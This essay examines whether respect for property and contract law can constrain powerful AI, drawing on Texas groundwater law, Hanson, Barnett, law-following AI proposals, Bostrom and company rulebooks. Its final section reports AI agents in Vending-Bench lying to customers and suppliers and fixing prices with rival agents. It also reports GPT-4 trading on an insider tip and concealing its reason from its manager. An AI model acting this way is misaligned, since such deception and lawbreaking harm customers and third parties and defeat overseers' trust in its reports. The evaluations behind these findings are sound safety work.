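# Is respecting existing property rights a sound constraint for powerful AI?

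## What would it mean for an AI to respect existing property rights?

Property law determines who may use a thing, sell it or keep the income from it, and who must stay away from it. Contract law lets people make binding agreements. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should prefer shared law to shared values when they think about future machines. Other writers have since taken up his idea that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) need not want what people want, as long as it follows existing property and contract law. For example, an AI that cared only about paperclips would still have to buy the steel to make them.

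Whether respecting existing property rights is a sound constraint for a powerful AI depends first on what the constraint covers. Suppose a client in Texas tells an AI to secure a large supply of water. The AI could steal the water or buy it. It could also sink a deep well on the client's land and pump so hard that water drains from under the neighbours' land, or lobby the state to change the rules. Almost everyone would forbid the theft and allow the purchase, but the pumping and lobbying are harder to judge.

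### Property as a bundle of relations

People tend to think of property as a tie between a person and a thing, and of ownership as nearly absolute. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described property as "sole and despotic dominion". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this full ownership with a rival concept, bundle theory, which treats property as a collection of separate legal relations between people. An owner can hold more or fewer of these relations, and different ones against different people.

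The vocabulary for those relations comes from the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different positions. Each position has a counterpart held by someone else.

| What the owner has | What the other person has | With a plot of land |
|---|---|---|
| A claim (a "right" in the strict sense) | A duty | The owner can insist that a stranger stay off, and the stranger must |
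| A privilege | A "no-right" | The owner may walk on the land, and the stranger has no ground for complaint |
| A power | A liability | The owner can sell, and the stranger must then keep off for the buyer's sake |
| An immunity | A disability | The stranger cannot sell the owner's land to anyone |

Hohfeld warned that a person's freedom to do something doesn't imply that other people have a duty not to interfere.

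Texas groundwater law offers a clear example. In 1996 the bottled-water company Ozarka began pumping about 90,000 gallons a day from land in Henderson County. Bart Sipriano and two other nearby landowners sued, saying that their wells were severely depleted soon afterwards. The Texas Supreme Court took their account as true and still ruled against them in 1999, in *Sipriano v. Great Spring Waters of America, Inc*. Under the "rule of capture", which the court had adopted in 1904, landowners may take all the water they can pump from under their land, and they owe nothing to a neighbour whose well runs dry. The few exceptions are malicious pumping, wilful waste, and negligence that makes a neighbour's land sink.

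In Hohfeld's terms, Sipriano and Ozarka each had a privilege to pump, but neither had a claim that the other leave any water behind. Under the *Ownership of Groundwater* section of the Texas Water Code, a landowner owns the groundwater below the surface as real property but has no right to capture any specific amount of it. So although Sipriano lost water that was in some sense his, nobody violated his property rights.

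The landowner's title is weak against a neighbour with a bigger pump but fairly strong against the state, so there is no single answer to who owns the water. Texas A&M AgriLife, a university extension service, notes that when regulators limit pumping, a landowner may in some cases have a "takings" claim, which is a demand for compensation.

Hohfeld supplied the types of relation. Lawyers usually turn to the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré for the contents of a typical bundle. His 1961 essay "Ownership" listed eleven standard incidents. Most are benefits: to possess the thing, use it, manage it, take its income, consume or sell it, keep it securely, leave it to heirs, and hold it with no end date. An owner also regains the rights granted under lesser interests, such as leases, when those interests end. The other two incidents are burdens, since owners must not use the thing harmfully and can lose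 it to pay their debts. The article *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* combines the two writers' accounts and concludes that the "bundle of rights" consists of rights, privileges, powers and immunities together with all their counterparts, including liabilities and disabilities.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron reports in *Property and Ownership* (2020) that critics of the bundle picture think it obscures a substantial relation between a person and a thing, and that even many who accept it think the right to exclude matters more than the other rights in the bundle. The picture is still useful here because an AI can leave an owner's power to exclude fully intact yet make the property nearly worthless, just as someone can empty Sipriano's well without setting foot on his land.

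Contract law adds duties that people create for themselves. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner, X, has promised Y not to sell to Z. X keeps the legal power to sell to Z, so the sale would be valid, but X no longer has the privilege of making it. An AI buying water could face the same situation if a rancher had promised the whole supply to a nearby town but would break the promise for a higher bid. The purchase would be valid, but the rancher would be in breach of contract, and a client whose AI had knowingly induced the breach might be liable too.

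Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, adds duties that people owe to strangers without having agreed to them, such as not to trespass, defraud, or injure by carelessness. It also sets many of the limits of property rights. The Texas Water Resources Institute has published a description of the rule of capture as "really a tort law concept". The description fits because the rule means you can't sue when a neighbor's pumping dries up your well. An AI that looked only at deeds and land registers would know who owns each parcel but not what its client may do there.

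### A constraint is different from a goal

A constraint limits how an AI may pursue its goal, whatever that goal is. Here the goal is to secure a water supply for the client. If protecting property were itself the goal, the AI would have a reason to pursue water thieves across Texas, and even to rob one landowner if that would stop the robbery of ten. As a constraint, respect for property only requires that the AI not rob anyone itself while it looks for water.

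*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea as a design for AI. It proposes that AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert, should be loyal to the people they work for but only within the law, and should refuse illegal actions even when a user orders them. A later commentary, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), describes this as making legality "an overriding objective". That phrase is slightly misleading, because an AI with legality as its objective might try to police everyone else, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want it to refuse to act illegally itself.

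An AI that respects property rights would not get the client's water by taking it from a river without permission, because the state owns the flow of every Texas river and natural stream (TxDOT, *Texas Water Code Chapter 11*). It also would not drill at an angle from the client's land until the well crossed under the boundary. That would be trespass, which the blog *Texas Water Law* (2009) lists among the five situations in which a landowner can sue over groundwater. Tricking a rancher into signing away a supply would be fraud. The AI could buy the water, because landowners may sell or lease their groundwater and move it to a neighbour, a company or a city, according to the Texas Groundwater Protection Committee, a state body.

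The constraint also allows an AI to drill a straight well on its client's own land and pump until the neighbours run dry, provided the local rules permit the well. This is the result most likely to surprise someone reassured by hearing that "the AI will respect your property". An AI with decent values might warn the neighbours or pay to deepen their wells, but the constraint requires neither. The exception for malice is narrow, since it covers only taking water for the sole purpose of injuring a neighbour. An AI that drained the farm next door in order to buy it cheaply would arguably fall outside the exception, because it would be seeking a bargain.

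The proviso about local rules applies widely. According to the Texas State Library, local groundwater districts manage about 89% of the state's groundwater, and landowners need a district's permission before they drill new wells. A short coded rule such as "never take another person's water" therefore wouldn't work as the constraint, because it would be too strict about straight wells and too vague about permits. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to read the law as written, keep track of changes to it, and consult lawyers in hard cases.

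### Three proposals that often travel together

So far the AI has been a servant. It drills and signs for a client, and the client ends up with the water. This is the most modest of the proposals that go under the name of respecting property: AIs that work for people never steal, defraud or break contracts. It requires the AI to have duties and nothing else. At present the law doesn't even supply those, since it addresses its commands to human beings, and reaches companies and governments through the humans who act for them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that AI agents lack legal personhood and yet in practice either comply with the law or violate it, which makes them "de facto" subjects of it. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law place duties on AI agents directly. The resulting status is "legal actorship without legal personhood", as *The Law-Following AI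 Framework* explains: the AI bears obligations and holds no rights in return. (Property is only a part of what O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. Their main worry is government AI that carries out unlawful orders, and they stress core constitutional and criminal law.)

A bolder proposal would let AIs own property themselves. An AI would then need the entitlements in Hohfeld's table, including claims against trespassers, a power to buy and sell, and an immunity against having others sell its things. It would have to be a legal person, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines as a human or other entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs with wages and savings would have a stake in the legal system and so a reason not to overturn it. If an AI expects to do better under the law than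 by rebelling, it has a self-interested reason to comply, and no engineer has to build obedience into it. In the Texas example, such an AI might own the ranch and the pump, or it might own the farm next door with the dry well and want a rule that protected it.

Respecting existing property rights could also decide who gets rich if AI multiplies the world's wealth. People who hold land, shares and other capital when the change comes would collect the gains, and people who live by their labour would get whatever wages remained. Assadi's essay describes a future in which humans are "pure rentiers", living on what they own once nobody needs their work. Waldron's *Property and Ownership* explains that once things have owners, a system of private property continues by itself through sales, gifts and bequests, and nobody within it has the job of watching the overall distribution. If data centres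 made East Texas water ten times as valuable, East Texas landowners would take the gain, and any concern for everyone else would be left to tax and welfare policy.

Each of these three proposals can be accepted without the others. AIs could serve people with perfect honesty in a country that taxed most of the gains from AI and shared them out equally, whether the AIs themselves owned nothing or a great deal. An argument for one proposal can seem to support the others when it doesn't. For example, Assadi points to the economic collapse in Russia after 1918, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized farm produce. The collapse is evidence about what happens when nobody can count on keeping anything, but it has little bearing on how large a share of the new wealth people should get for having owned the right stocks in 2026.

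### Today's titles, or the law as it changes?

"Existing" property rights could mean two things. On the titles reading, the constraint protects what people hold on a given date, such as a ranch, wells or shares. On the system reading, the AI must obey the property and contract law in force, including taxes, court rulings and lawful changes to that law. Both readings rule out simple theft, but they differ when the law changes, as it is doing now in East Texas.

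Companies tied to Kyle Bass, a Dallas investor, applied to the Neches & Trinity Valleys Groundwater Conservation District for permits to drill 43 high-capacity wells across two counties, enough to extract billions of gallons. The district suspended 40 of the applications in 2025 and adopted a moratorium on most new permits in May 2026. Bass's companies sued in federal court that July. Bass said in a statement that regulators "cannot simply change the rules to pick winners and losers" (Huff, 2026, *Dallas millionaire files lawsuit against groundwater district*). The district's lawyer disputes the allegations. KTBB's *Groundwater dispute returns to court* reports that at the end of November a state appeals court sent the parallel case over the permits back to a trial court, where the district will have to defend the suspension.

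Which reading is stricter depends on whom the AI works for. On the system reading, an AI working for a landowner in Bass's position may help to fight the moratorium in court, but it may not drill in the meantime. On the titles reading, with a date before the moratorium, the constraint wouldn't prevent it from drilling, because drilling would take nothing that belonged to anyone else. An AI working for the district can process suspensions on the system reading unless a court rules them unlawful. On the titles reading it may have to refuse, because it would be helping to strip a landowner of something that came with the land. These results on the titles reading depend heavily on the date chosen. If the date is June 2026, the moratorium is already part of what the landowner holds.

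The readings also differ on lobbying. Texas legislators tried more than once in 2025 to change landowners' rights. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that House Bill 27 appeared to run counter to the rule of capture. Another bill, which was dead by mid-August according to BillTrack50's *TX HB215* (2025), dealt with the liability of landowners whose wells can produce 25,000 gallons a day or more. Ozarka pumped more than three times that amount in the *Sipriano* case. On the system reading, an AI may campaign for or against such bills as long as it doesn't bribe or deceive anyone. On the titles reading, campaigning for a law that reduces what present owners hold looks like a slower form of theft.

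The system reading is closer to how property works, because freezing titles on a given date would give owners more protection than they have ever had. Honoré's list of what ownership involves includes the owner's exposure to creditors. Hohfeld notes that a sheriff with a court's writ has a power to sell an owner's land, and that the owner has a matching liability. In 1917 Texans amended their constitution to make conserving natural resources a public duty and assign it to the legislature, so anyone who has bought a Texas ranch since then has bought it subject to regulation.

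Still, the titles reading addresses a real worry. The system reading protects people only as well as the lawmaking process does, and Kolt expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it. If the AI seeking the water is also the most persuasive lobbyist in Austin, its obedience to whatever the legislature passes protects people less than it seems to.

### Would it hold, and should it?

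If the constraint has a definite content, two separate questions remain. One is stability, or whether powerful AIs would keep to the constraint when they could profit by breaking it. For example, if an AI could drill a slanted well under a neighbour's boundary without anyone ever finding out, something other than law enforcement would have to stop it. When AIs work for people, their restraint depends mostly on whether their training succeeded. When AIs own property themselves, it depends mainly on incentives. Assadi argues that secure property is a focal point, a rule that people or AIs settle on because each expects the others to do so. An AI that helped to seize human property would then have reason to worry that its own might be seized next.

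The other question is legitimacy, whether the people bound by an arrangement have good reason to accept it. Waldron argues that private property always needs justifying, because it lets individuals decide how to use scarce resources without regard to others' needs and then uses public money and force to uphold their decisions. Some justifications, including the different ones given by John Locke and Robert Nozick, depend on where holdings came from. Others depend on how the rules work now. For example, Sipriano could be told, truthfully, that he had the same privilege to pump as Ozarka, but that privilege is worth much more to the party with the bigger pump, which a capable AI would probably have.

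A property arrangement can last without being fair. Texas's rule of capture for groundwater dates from 1904, and the state's Supreme Court kept it in 1955, 1978 and 1999, although in 1978 the court called some aspects of it "harsh and outmoded". A concurring opinion in *Sipriano*, the 1999 case, found that neither of the original reasons for the rule remained valid, and that Texas was the last western state to keep it. One of those reasons had been that groundwater moved in ways too "secret, occult, and concealed" for judges to administer any rules about it. The judges of 1904 thus rejected a plausibly fairer arrangement, in which neighbours owed each other something for the water they took, partly because they did not believe that anyone could enforce it.

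## Why build on law instead of shared values?

The Texas judges of 1904 chose a rule they could administer over one that might have been fairer. Hanson made a similar choice about machines in 2009. He had asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of robots they would like to live with, and most wanted weak ones: short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots had to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were overlooking what mattered most.

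Hanson asked people to imagine that they had to leave their country and pick another. They would want friends nearby, good things at low prices and few thieves. They wouldn't look for a country whose inhabitants were stupid and sickly, and they probably wouldn't consult the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about whether the locals valued their skills and much more about whether the locals left their savings alone. Hanson argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, everyone will be in the retiree's position, with little to sell and a need to live off what they own. He expected the economy to be so rich by then that even a modest "retirement income" would buy a comfortable place, if not a central one.

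Hanson attached the condition that robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. A retiree in Florida is safe partly because the courts that would try anyone who burgled her home also settle disputes between working Floridians, who therefore need those courts too. If robots used a separate legal system for humans, they could let it decay without harming themselves.

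He also granted that immigrants who arrive in large numbers might vote to overturn the law, and that unhappy ones might revolt. He didn't discuss another gap in his analogy. The retiree can ignore the values survey because every country on the list is full of humans, and hardly any of them are indifferent to whether old people live or die.

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that an AI that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence would be enough to make long-run human survival unlikely. Hanson answered him in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, which compares the reasons for fearing robots to the reasons people have for fearing foreigners. One is an inherited fear of strangers, which Hanson thinks explains the worry without justifying it, since trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. Another is that rich newcomers will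 outbid everyone for scarce things such as houses with sea views. Shared values make this problem worse, because robots that prefer mountains won't bid for those houses. The remaining fear is of war and theft, which Hanson takes seriously, but he credits their decline over the past few centuries to better ways of making commitments and monitoring what others do, and gives little credit to empathy.

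Some readers took him to mean that a robot's values don't matter. He added a note saying they do, but that people's obsession with values crowds out more useful work, such as getting humans and robots to live among each other so that alliances include both.

Hanson also says that when cars arrived, horses did far worse than the people who loved working with them, because most horses could no longer earn their keep. He thinks people can avoid this fate with modest savings and secure property rights. His argument depends heavily on property rights, because a person whose labour has lost its value and whose savings nobody respects is in the same position as the horses.

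### Rules are easier to check than motives

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, agreed with Hanson that law would get more attention than values. Her own reason was that the smarter something is, the harder it is to predict how it will get what it wants. Someone who plays a chess grandmaster can guess the result but not the moves. So outsiders will struggle to tell from a very intelligent system's conduct whether it has the values its makers describe, because they don't know what those values would lead it to do.

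Her example is a utilitarian, a person who aims at the greatest total good, who pushes you in front of a train. To tell whether they did it for the greater good or out of spite, you would have to redo all their calculations and trust the information that went into them. You can tell whether someone broke a rule against pushing people in front of trains without doing those calculations.

Grace observed that people already live with companies, which are hard to read in the same way. A company paid to make red paint cheaply may well pollute a river to do so. The usual response is to regulate what companies do rather than examine their motives. It is hard enough to find out whether a firm gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and close to impossible to work out whether its policy on them is the best one by some agreed set of values.

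Grace also noticed that people who discuss giving an AI good values tend to imagine that "we" will build it. In fact, nearly everyone will be an outsider who has to trust the builder's judgement, goodness and competence. A programmer may have reason to be confident about what an AI wants, but outsiders can only observe its behavior.

This is a good argument that rules are easier to check than values, but rules can still be hard to check. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that catching an AI agent breaking the law will often be difficult or costly, and more so as agents get better at deception. A clean record is also limited evidence, because it shows how an AI behaves when someone can punish it, and people most want to know how it will behave when nobody can.

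### Working for paperclips

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made the fullest case for bringing AIs into the existing system of law and trade. He starts from a common definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI could fit this definition because it shares the person's goals or because it is working for wages. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could keep a company's books and spend its pay on paperclips, leaving both the AI and the company better off.

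Barnett thinks the first kind of AI is much harder to build. When a very capable system pursues a goal to the limit, a small mistake in the goal can cause an enormous loss. Employment can work despite such mistakes, since an employer doesn't need to know or approve of what the bookkeeper buys with their wages.

He would therefore let AIs own property, sign contracts and sell their labour, while people kept their influence through the capital they already hold and through entitlements such as welfare. He also thinks this would make AIs more honest. An AI that owns nothing, and whose owner can rewrite it or shut it down at will, has reason to hide any goal the owner would dislike. With legal protection it could state the goal openly and bargain. If the AI turned out to share human values after all, the policy would have cost little, because it could give its wages away to the people it cared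 about. Barnett would combine these rights with monitoring and other controls. (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and Assadi supply the game theory, which concerns why AIs might find peace more profitable than conquest.)

One commenter objected to calling the wage-earning AI "aligned", arguing that it is a misaligned AI that happens to find cooperation useful. Barnett replied that most people are misaligned with each other in this sense. Strangers cook and serve meals in restaurants because customers pay them, and society doesn't collapse into violence. The commenter reasonably answered that most people at least don't want to see strangers suffer. A cook who didn't care at all whether the diners lived would need closer supervision than restaurants usually provide.

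Another exchange concerned whether property rights would make an AI honest. If the paperclip AI may own property, it can get more paperclips than before, but it might get still more by also secretly releasing a pandemic that killed some of the humans in its way. Property rights remove its reason to lie about wanting to own things, but not its reasons to lie about whatever is still illegal. Barnett answers that an AI of roughly human ability would decide crime was not worth the risk, because prison or deactivation would stop it from buying paperclips. That seems right for such an AI, but it doesn't cover the more capable systems that worry people most.

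Barnett concedes that AIs may also need some cultural assimilation and a tendency to seek compromise and avoid violence. These are values, but they amount to far less than a complete human morality and might be easier to instill through training.

### A law for people who disagree

In Hanson's and Barnett's accounts, AIs mostly obey the law because it is in their interest. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs that obey even when it isn't. They draw on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who on one reading breaks the law whenever the gain exceeds the likely penalty. They call an AI that takes this attitude on its user's behalf an "AI henchman". It is completely loyal to its user and avoids crimes only when they might get the user into trouble. The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" from which a person accepts rules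 as a guide to conduct without necessarily thinking them morally right. An AI could thus follow the rule of capture without having an opinion on whether it was fair to Sipriano.

The law already expects human agents to refuse unlawful orders. An employee owes obedience only to lawful instructions and can't escape liability by saying the boss ordered it. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty to it. These rules work partly because people fear personal consequences, a fear an AI henchman wouldn't have.

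O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to withhold the doses. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue for violation of his constitutional rights and will probably recover money. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner can't sue it, because it isn't a legal person. He can't sue the state either if the state has strong immunity under its own law, and the medical staff aren't liable because the AI deceived them. In that case no one is liable for the injury, so it matters a great deal that the AI refuses to cause it.

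The same worry applies to governments. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to go along. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

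An AI with good values would presumably also refuse to blind a prisoner, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry about who would choose those values. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while it drew couples of other races. Google had been trying to increase the variety of people in its pictures, but many critics thought it was imposing its employees' politics on everyone else. Developers are a tiny and unrepresentative group, whereas elected legislators make the law in a republic. People also agree on the sources of law, such as constitutions, statutes and past cases. Courts can settle what the law means, but no similar body can settle disagreements about ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if AIs reliably obeyed the law, developers and users could safely give them a wider variety of values.

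These arguments for building on law depend on elections and independent courts. They are weak in a dictatorship, where an AI that follows the law may be doing just what the dictator wants. They also favour the system reading of the constraint over the titles reading. If law deserves obedience because citizens can change it, an AI has to accept lawful changes that leave present owners with less.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't present law as sufficient. They point out that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones. They are unsure which laws an AI should follow beyond the most basic, and are open to letting it take some legal risks. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) came out of a meeting of more than forty scholars on such questions and is not meant to report a consensus.

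### Letting rivals buy shares

The proposals so far concern how AIs treat people's property. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts with how governments treat the property of the companies building AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, addresses the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. He would leave it to one or more corporations, under five conditions:

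- People and institutions around the world can buy shares.
- Legal and practical safeguards reduce the risk of expropriation.
- The companies have stronger internal governance than ordinary firms.
- A government sets the rules for responsible development, perhaps in partnership with the companies.
- States add whatever further international agreements are desirable and feasible.

In his main example, a company called AGI Corp is based in the United States. Some of its shares carry more votes than others, and foreign governments may invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government can block products it considers unsafe, but it promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. AGI Corp puts some of its data centres abroad so that no single government could seize everything.

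Bostrom's first reason is that the rules of shareholding are old and well entrenched, while a new agency for AGI would still have to earn trust. He contrasts these rules with promises between states. During the Second World War, the United States agreed with Britain that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. In American courts, a later statute overrides even a ratified treaty. However, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and Bostrom notes that foreign shareholders can sue for it. He admits exceptions, including the property Japanese Americans lost through internment during the war.

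His second reason is that broad ownership would leave powerful people with less to fight over. A Chinese official with shares in AGI Corp would have something to lose by sabotaging it, and an American senator with shares would have a reason to oppose seizing it. The plan is also close to how companies already develop AI, so it would be easier to adopt than a new international body.

Bostrom defends the plan's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that global stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it and everyone else would own nothing, for a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Open investment is less unequal by this measure, but most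 of humanity would own little or nothing of the company in either case, so the comparison is a stronger argument against nationalisation than for shareholding.

When Bostrom posted the paper online, one critic, the computer engineer Wei Dai, objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had increased the risk of human extinction. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to contribute to that risk. Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He said governments could still tax them more, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars, though a rate near 100% would amount to confiscation. His reply is about keeping promises and doesn't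 address Dai's complaint, which was about whether the investors deserve the money.

Another critic worried that profit corrupts people, as it did in the tobacco industry. Bostrom thought government officials and heads of charities were just as likely to abuse their positions, and pointed out that under his plan both the company and the government could veto a dangerous project. To the objection that China protects investors poorly, he replied that this makes a Chinese version of the plan less likely but doesn't make it less desirable. That may be true, but China's poor protection of investors weakens the claim that the rules are tested, since they have worked in some countries and not in others.

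Bostrom concedes that his plan doesn't particularly address an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative. He says the rival plans share this gap. He intends his plan for the period before full superintelligence. The plan could help stop people from fighting over AI, but it gives an AI no particular reason to respect anyone's shares.

Bostrom's plan is also in tension with the case for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues trust the law because legislatures can change it, but Bostrom's investors need assurances that legislatures won't change it on the points that matter most to them.

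### Is law only second best?

Grace sided with Hanson but thought he had understated the benefits of shared values. People gain a lot from trading with the world economy, but she wrote that they would gain far more from "the world economy's most heartfelt wish being to please you". In principle, an AI that cares about people would be much better for them than one that only trades with them.

She also separated two meanings of "shared values". Two people who each want their own pleasure share a value in one sense, but neither benefits from the other's having it. AI researchers who talk about shared values mean that the AI should want things to go well for people. Hanson's point about sea views is an objection to relying on shared values in the first sense, because neighbours with the same tastes compete for the same houses. It has little force against the second, because a neighbour who wanted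 you to have the sea view would let you have it.

The comparison is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out each approach's chance of success. Let *V* be how good the future is for people if developers succeed in making an AI that cares about them, and *T* how good it is if AIs merely trade and keep the law. Let *p* be the chance that the first approach succeeds and *q* the chance that the second does. If failure counts as zero in both cases, law is the better choice when *qT* is greater than *pV*, or equivalently when *q*/*p* is greater than *V*/*T*. If a caring AI would be ten times as good for people, law has to be more than ten times as likely to work, which is impossible unless the chance of getting the values right is below 10%.

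Hanson could dispute the figure of ten for *V*/*T*. If trade already gives everyone a comfortable retirement, a devoted AI may not add much that people badly want, and the ratio may be close to one. He and Barnett can also argue that *q* is well above *p*, because rules are easier to check and trade still works despite small errors. Neither estimates these quantities, and doing so would be hard.

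Developers could also try to build on both law and shared values. One reader asked Hanson why engineers who could make a robot value obedience to the law wouldn't also give it other good values. A critic of *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's earlier version of the proposal, argued that an AI that followed human preferences would already obey any obviously good law. Both are right about an AI whose values turn out as its makers intended, but a commitment to law is a useful safeguard in case they don't.

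How well law insures against bad values in an AI depends on why the AI obeys it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI has to be trained to follow the law with techniques that frequently fail, so whatever went wrong with its values may also have gone wrong with its respect for law. Obedience based on incentives, as in Hanson's and Barnett's accounts, doesn't depend on training in the same way, but it does require the AI to have something to fear or gain from others.

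Grace's comparison therefore makes law second best, but it doesn't refute Hanson as long as others are strong enough to matter. She thought rules would matter more if AIs improve gradually and none outgrows human society as a whole, which she thought more likely, and values would matter more if the first powerful AI leaves only its programmer with a say. Hanson's retiree example depends on the country having many inhabitants who rely on the courts to deal with one another. If the country had only one inhabitant, who also controlled the police, the retiree would be wise to ask about that person's values first.

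## How far do today's AI systems keep to property and contract law?

Today's AI systems already spend money and make deals for their users, and their makers have published documents on how they should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a rulebook called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. But today's systems still depend on people, so we can't be sure from their behaviour what a much stronger system would do.

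### What the rulebooks require

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, had a broad rule that the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrated the rule with shoplifting. The model should refuse to give tips on getting away with it, but should help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to watch for. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version kept a rule called "Comply with applicable laws", which concerned the assistant's own actions.

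The rule against violating laws gets its force from the way OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions. "Root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation. Most root rules, including this one, are prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing by default. So if a client orders the AI to trick a rancher out of a water supply, the order ranks below the rule against it. The rule is a constraint in the strict sense, and OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own.

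The 2025 Spec also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's reasons for having rules. That is a sensible reason for a business, but a weaker reason to obey the law where nobody would sue OpenAI.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the values concern third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

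*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts of the spec. The description of root rules now puts more emphasis on breaking applicable laws and exposing private information, and less on physical harm, which Mowshowitz considers a change for the worse. The rule on controlling side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so users can override it. A Texas landowner could apparently tell the AI not to worry about the neighbours' wells, though the AI would still have to get the drilling permit.

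In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic relies more on character than on ranked rules. It asks Claude to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, which includes following relevant laws and not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. When Claude bargains for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests.

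The constitution also absolutely prohibits a short list of catastrophic actions, such as helping to make biological weapons. Theft, fraud and breach of contract aren't on the list. The constitution includes the rule of law and intellectual property among many things Claude should weigh. Anthropic wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible.

On paper, OpenAI's models have a firmer ban on lawbreaking, while Claude has more room to refuse a job that is lawful but cruel. Neither document gives property separate protection. OpenAI's models have to respect property because property law is part of the applicable law, which is the system reading of the constraint.

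### Withheld refunds and fixed prices

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, from late 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Its instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its final account balance, which is its score.

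In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record, finishing with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When Andon Labs read the logs, it found that Claude had lied to customers and suppliers. Claude promised one customer a refund for an expired item, then reasoned that every dollar mattered and never paid. It also got lower prices from suppliers by promising to buy only from them, while it was buying from others.

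In another version from Andon Labs, several agents run competing machines in the same place. Claude emailed its rivals and persuaded them to charge the same prices, such as $2.50 for standard items. In the United States, it is a crime for competitors to agree on prices.

The instruction to do whatever it takes is a weak excuse for Claude, since a human manager would normally understand that it didn't include fraud. A better excuse is that Claude showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation, and people who bluff at poker aren't defrauding anyone. But that is reassuring only if an AI never mistakes a real business for a game. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's 2026 rulebook addresses this danger with a root rule, which now requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that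 the rule mentions only side effects, since an unpaid refund is a direct effect.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's offices, where its legal troubles looked more like carelessness. In late 2025 an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions later at a price fixed in advance. The AI managers supported the proposal until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. The ban covers trading on exchanges, so a private deal for actual onions may well have been legal. The shopkeeping agent also offered an employee a job guarding against shoplifters at $10 an hour, far below California's minimum wage.

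In 2023 the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-4, acting as a trader at a simulated firm, would trade on an illegal insider tip and then hide its reason for the trade from its manager.

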